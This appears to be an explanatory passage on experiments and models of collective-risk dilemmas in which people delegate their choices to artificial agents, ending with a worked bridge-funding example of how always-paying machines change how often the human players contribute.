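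Later work looked at the errors people make when they delegate. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a badly chosen delegate is still better than making mistakes while playing oneself. In a 2025 experiment by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people who programmed their delegates solved the dilemma accurately but without precision (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*). Precision matters because a group that falls 2 units short can lose everything.

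### People and agents in the same group

In a further treatment, Domingos and colleagues formed 16 groups of three people and three programs. They took the programs from groups that had succeeded in the second treatment, hoping the programs would encourage people to contribute. Participants knew their group included programs but not which players they were. The groups' success fell back to the level of groups made up only of people, and participants tended to assume that the programs contributed less than people did.

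*The art of compensation* (2022) uses an evolutionary model to study groups that mix agents whose behaviour is fixed with players who adapt to what earns most. Adding agents to a group that could not reach the threshold by itself always made success more likely. But at high risk, the mixed group did worse than a group of the same size made up only of adaptive players. The paper therefore stresses that whether a mixed group does better or worse depends on which group it is compared with.

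Suppose two of the five households in the bridge example hand their decision to machines that always pay, so that the bridge needs only one more payment from the other three. Those three now face a volunteer's dilemma in which the stable share of contributors is 50%, so at least one of them pays 87.5% of the time. Five ordinary households at their stable mix of 71% build the bridge 86% of the time. The machines therefore make the bridge only slightly more likely to be built, and their main effect is that the other households pay less often.

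When the cost is 16 instead of 10, five ordinary households all end up not contributing, and the bridge isn't built. If two of the five are machines that always contribute, the other three settle into contributing about 37% of the time, and the bridge is built three times out of four.
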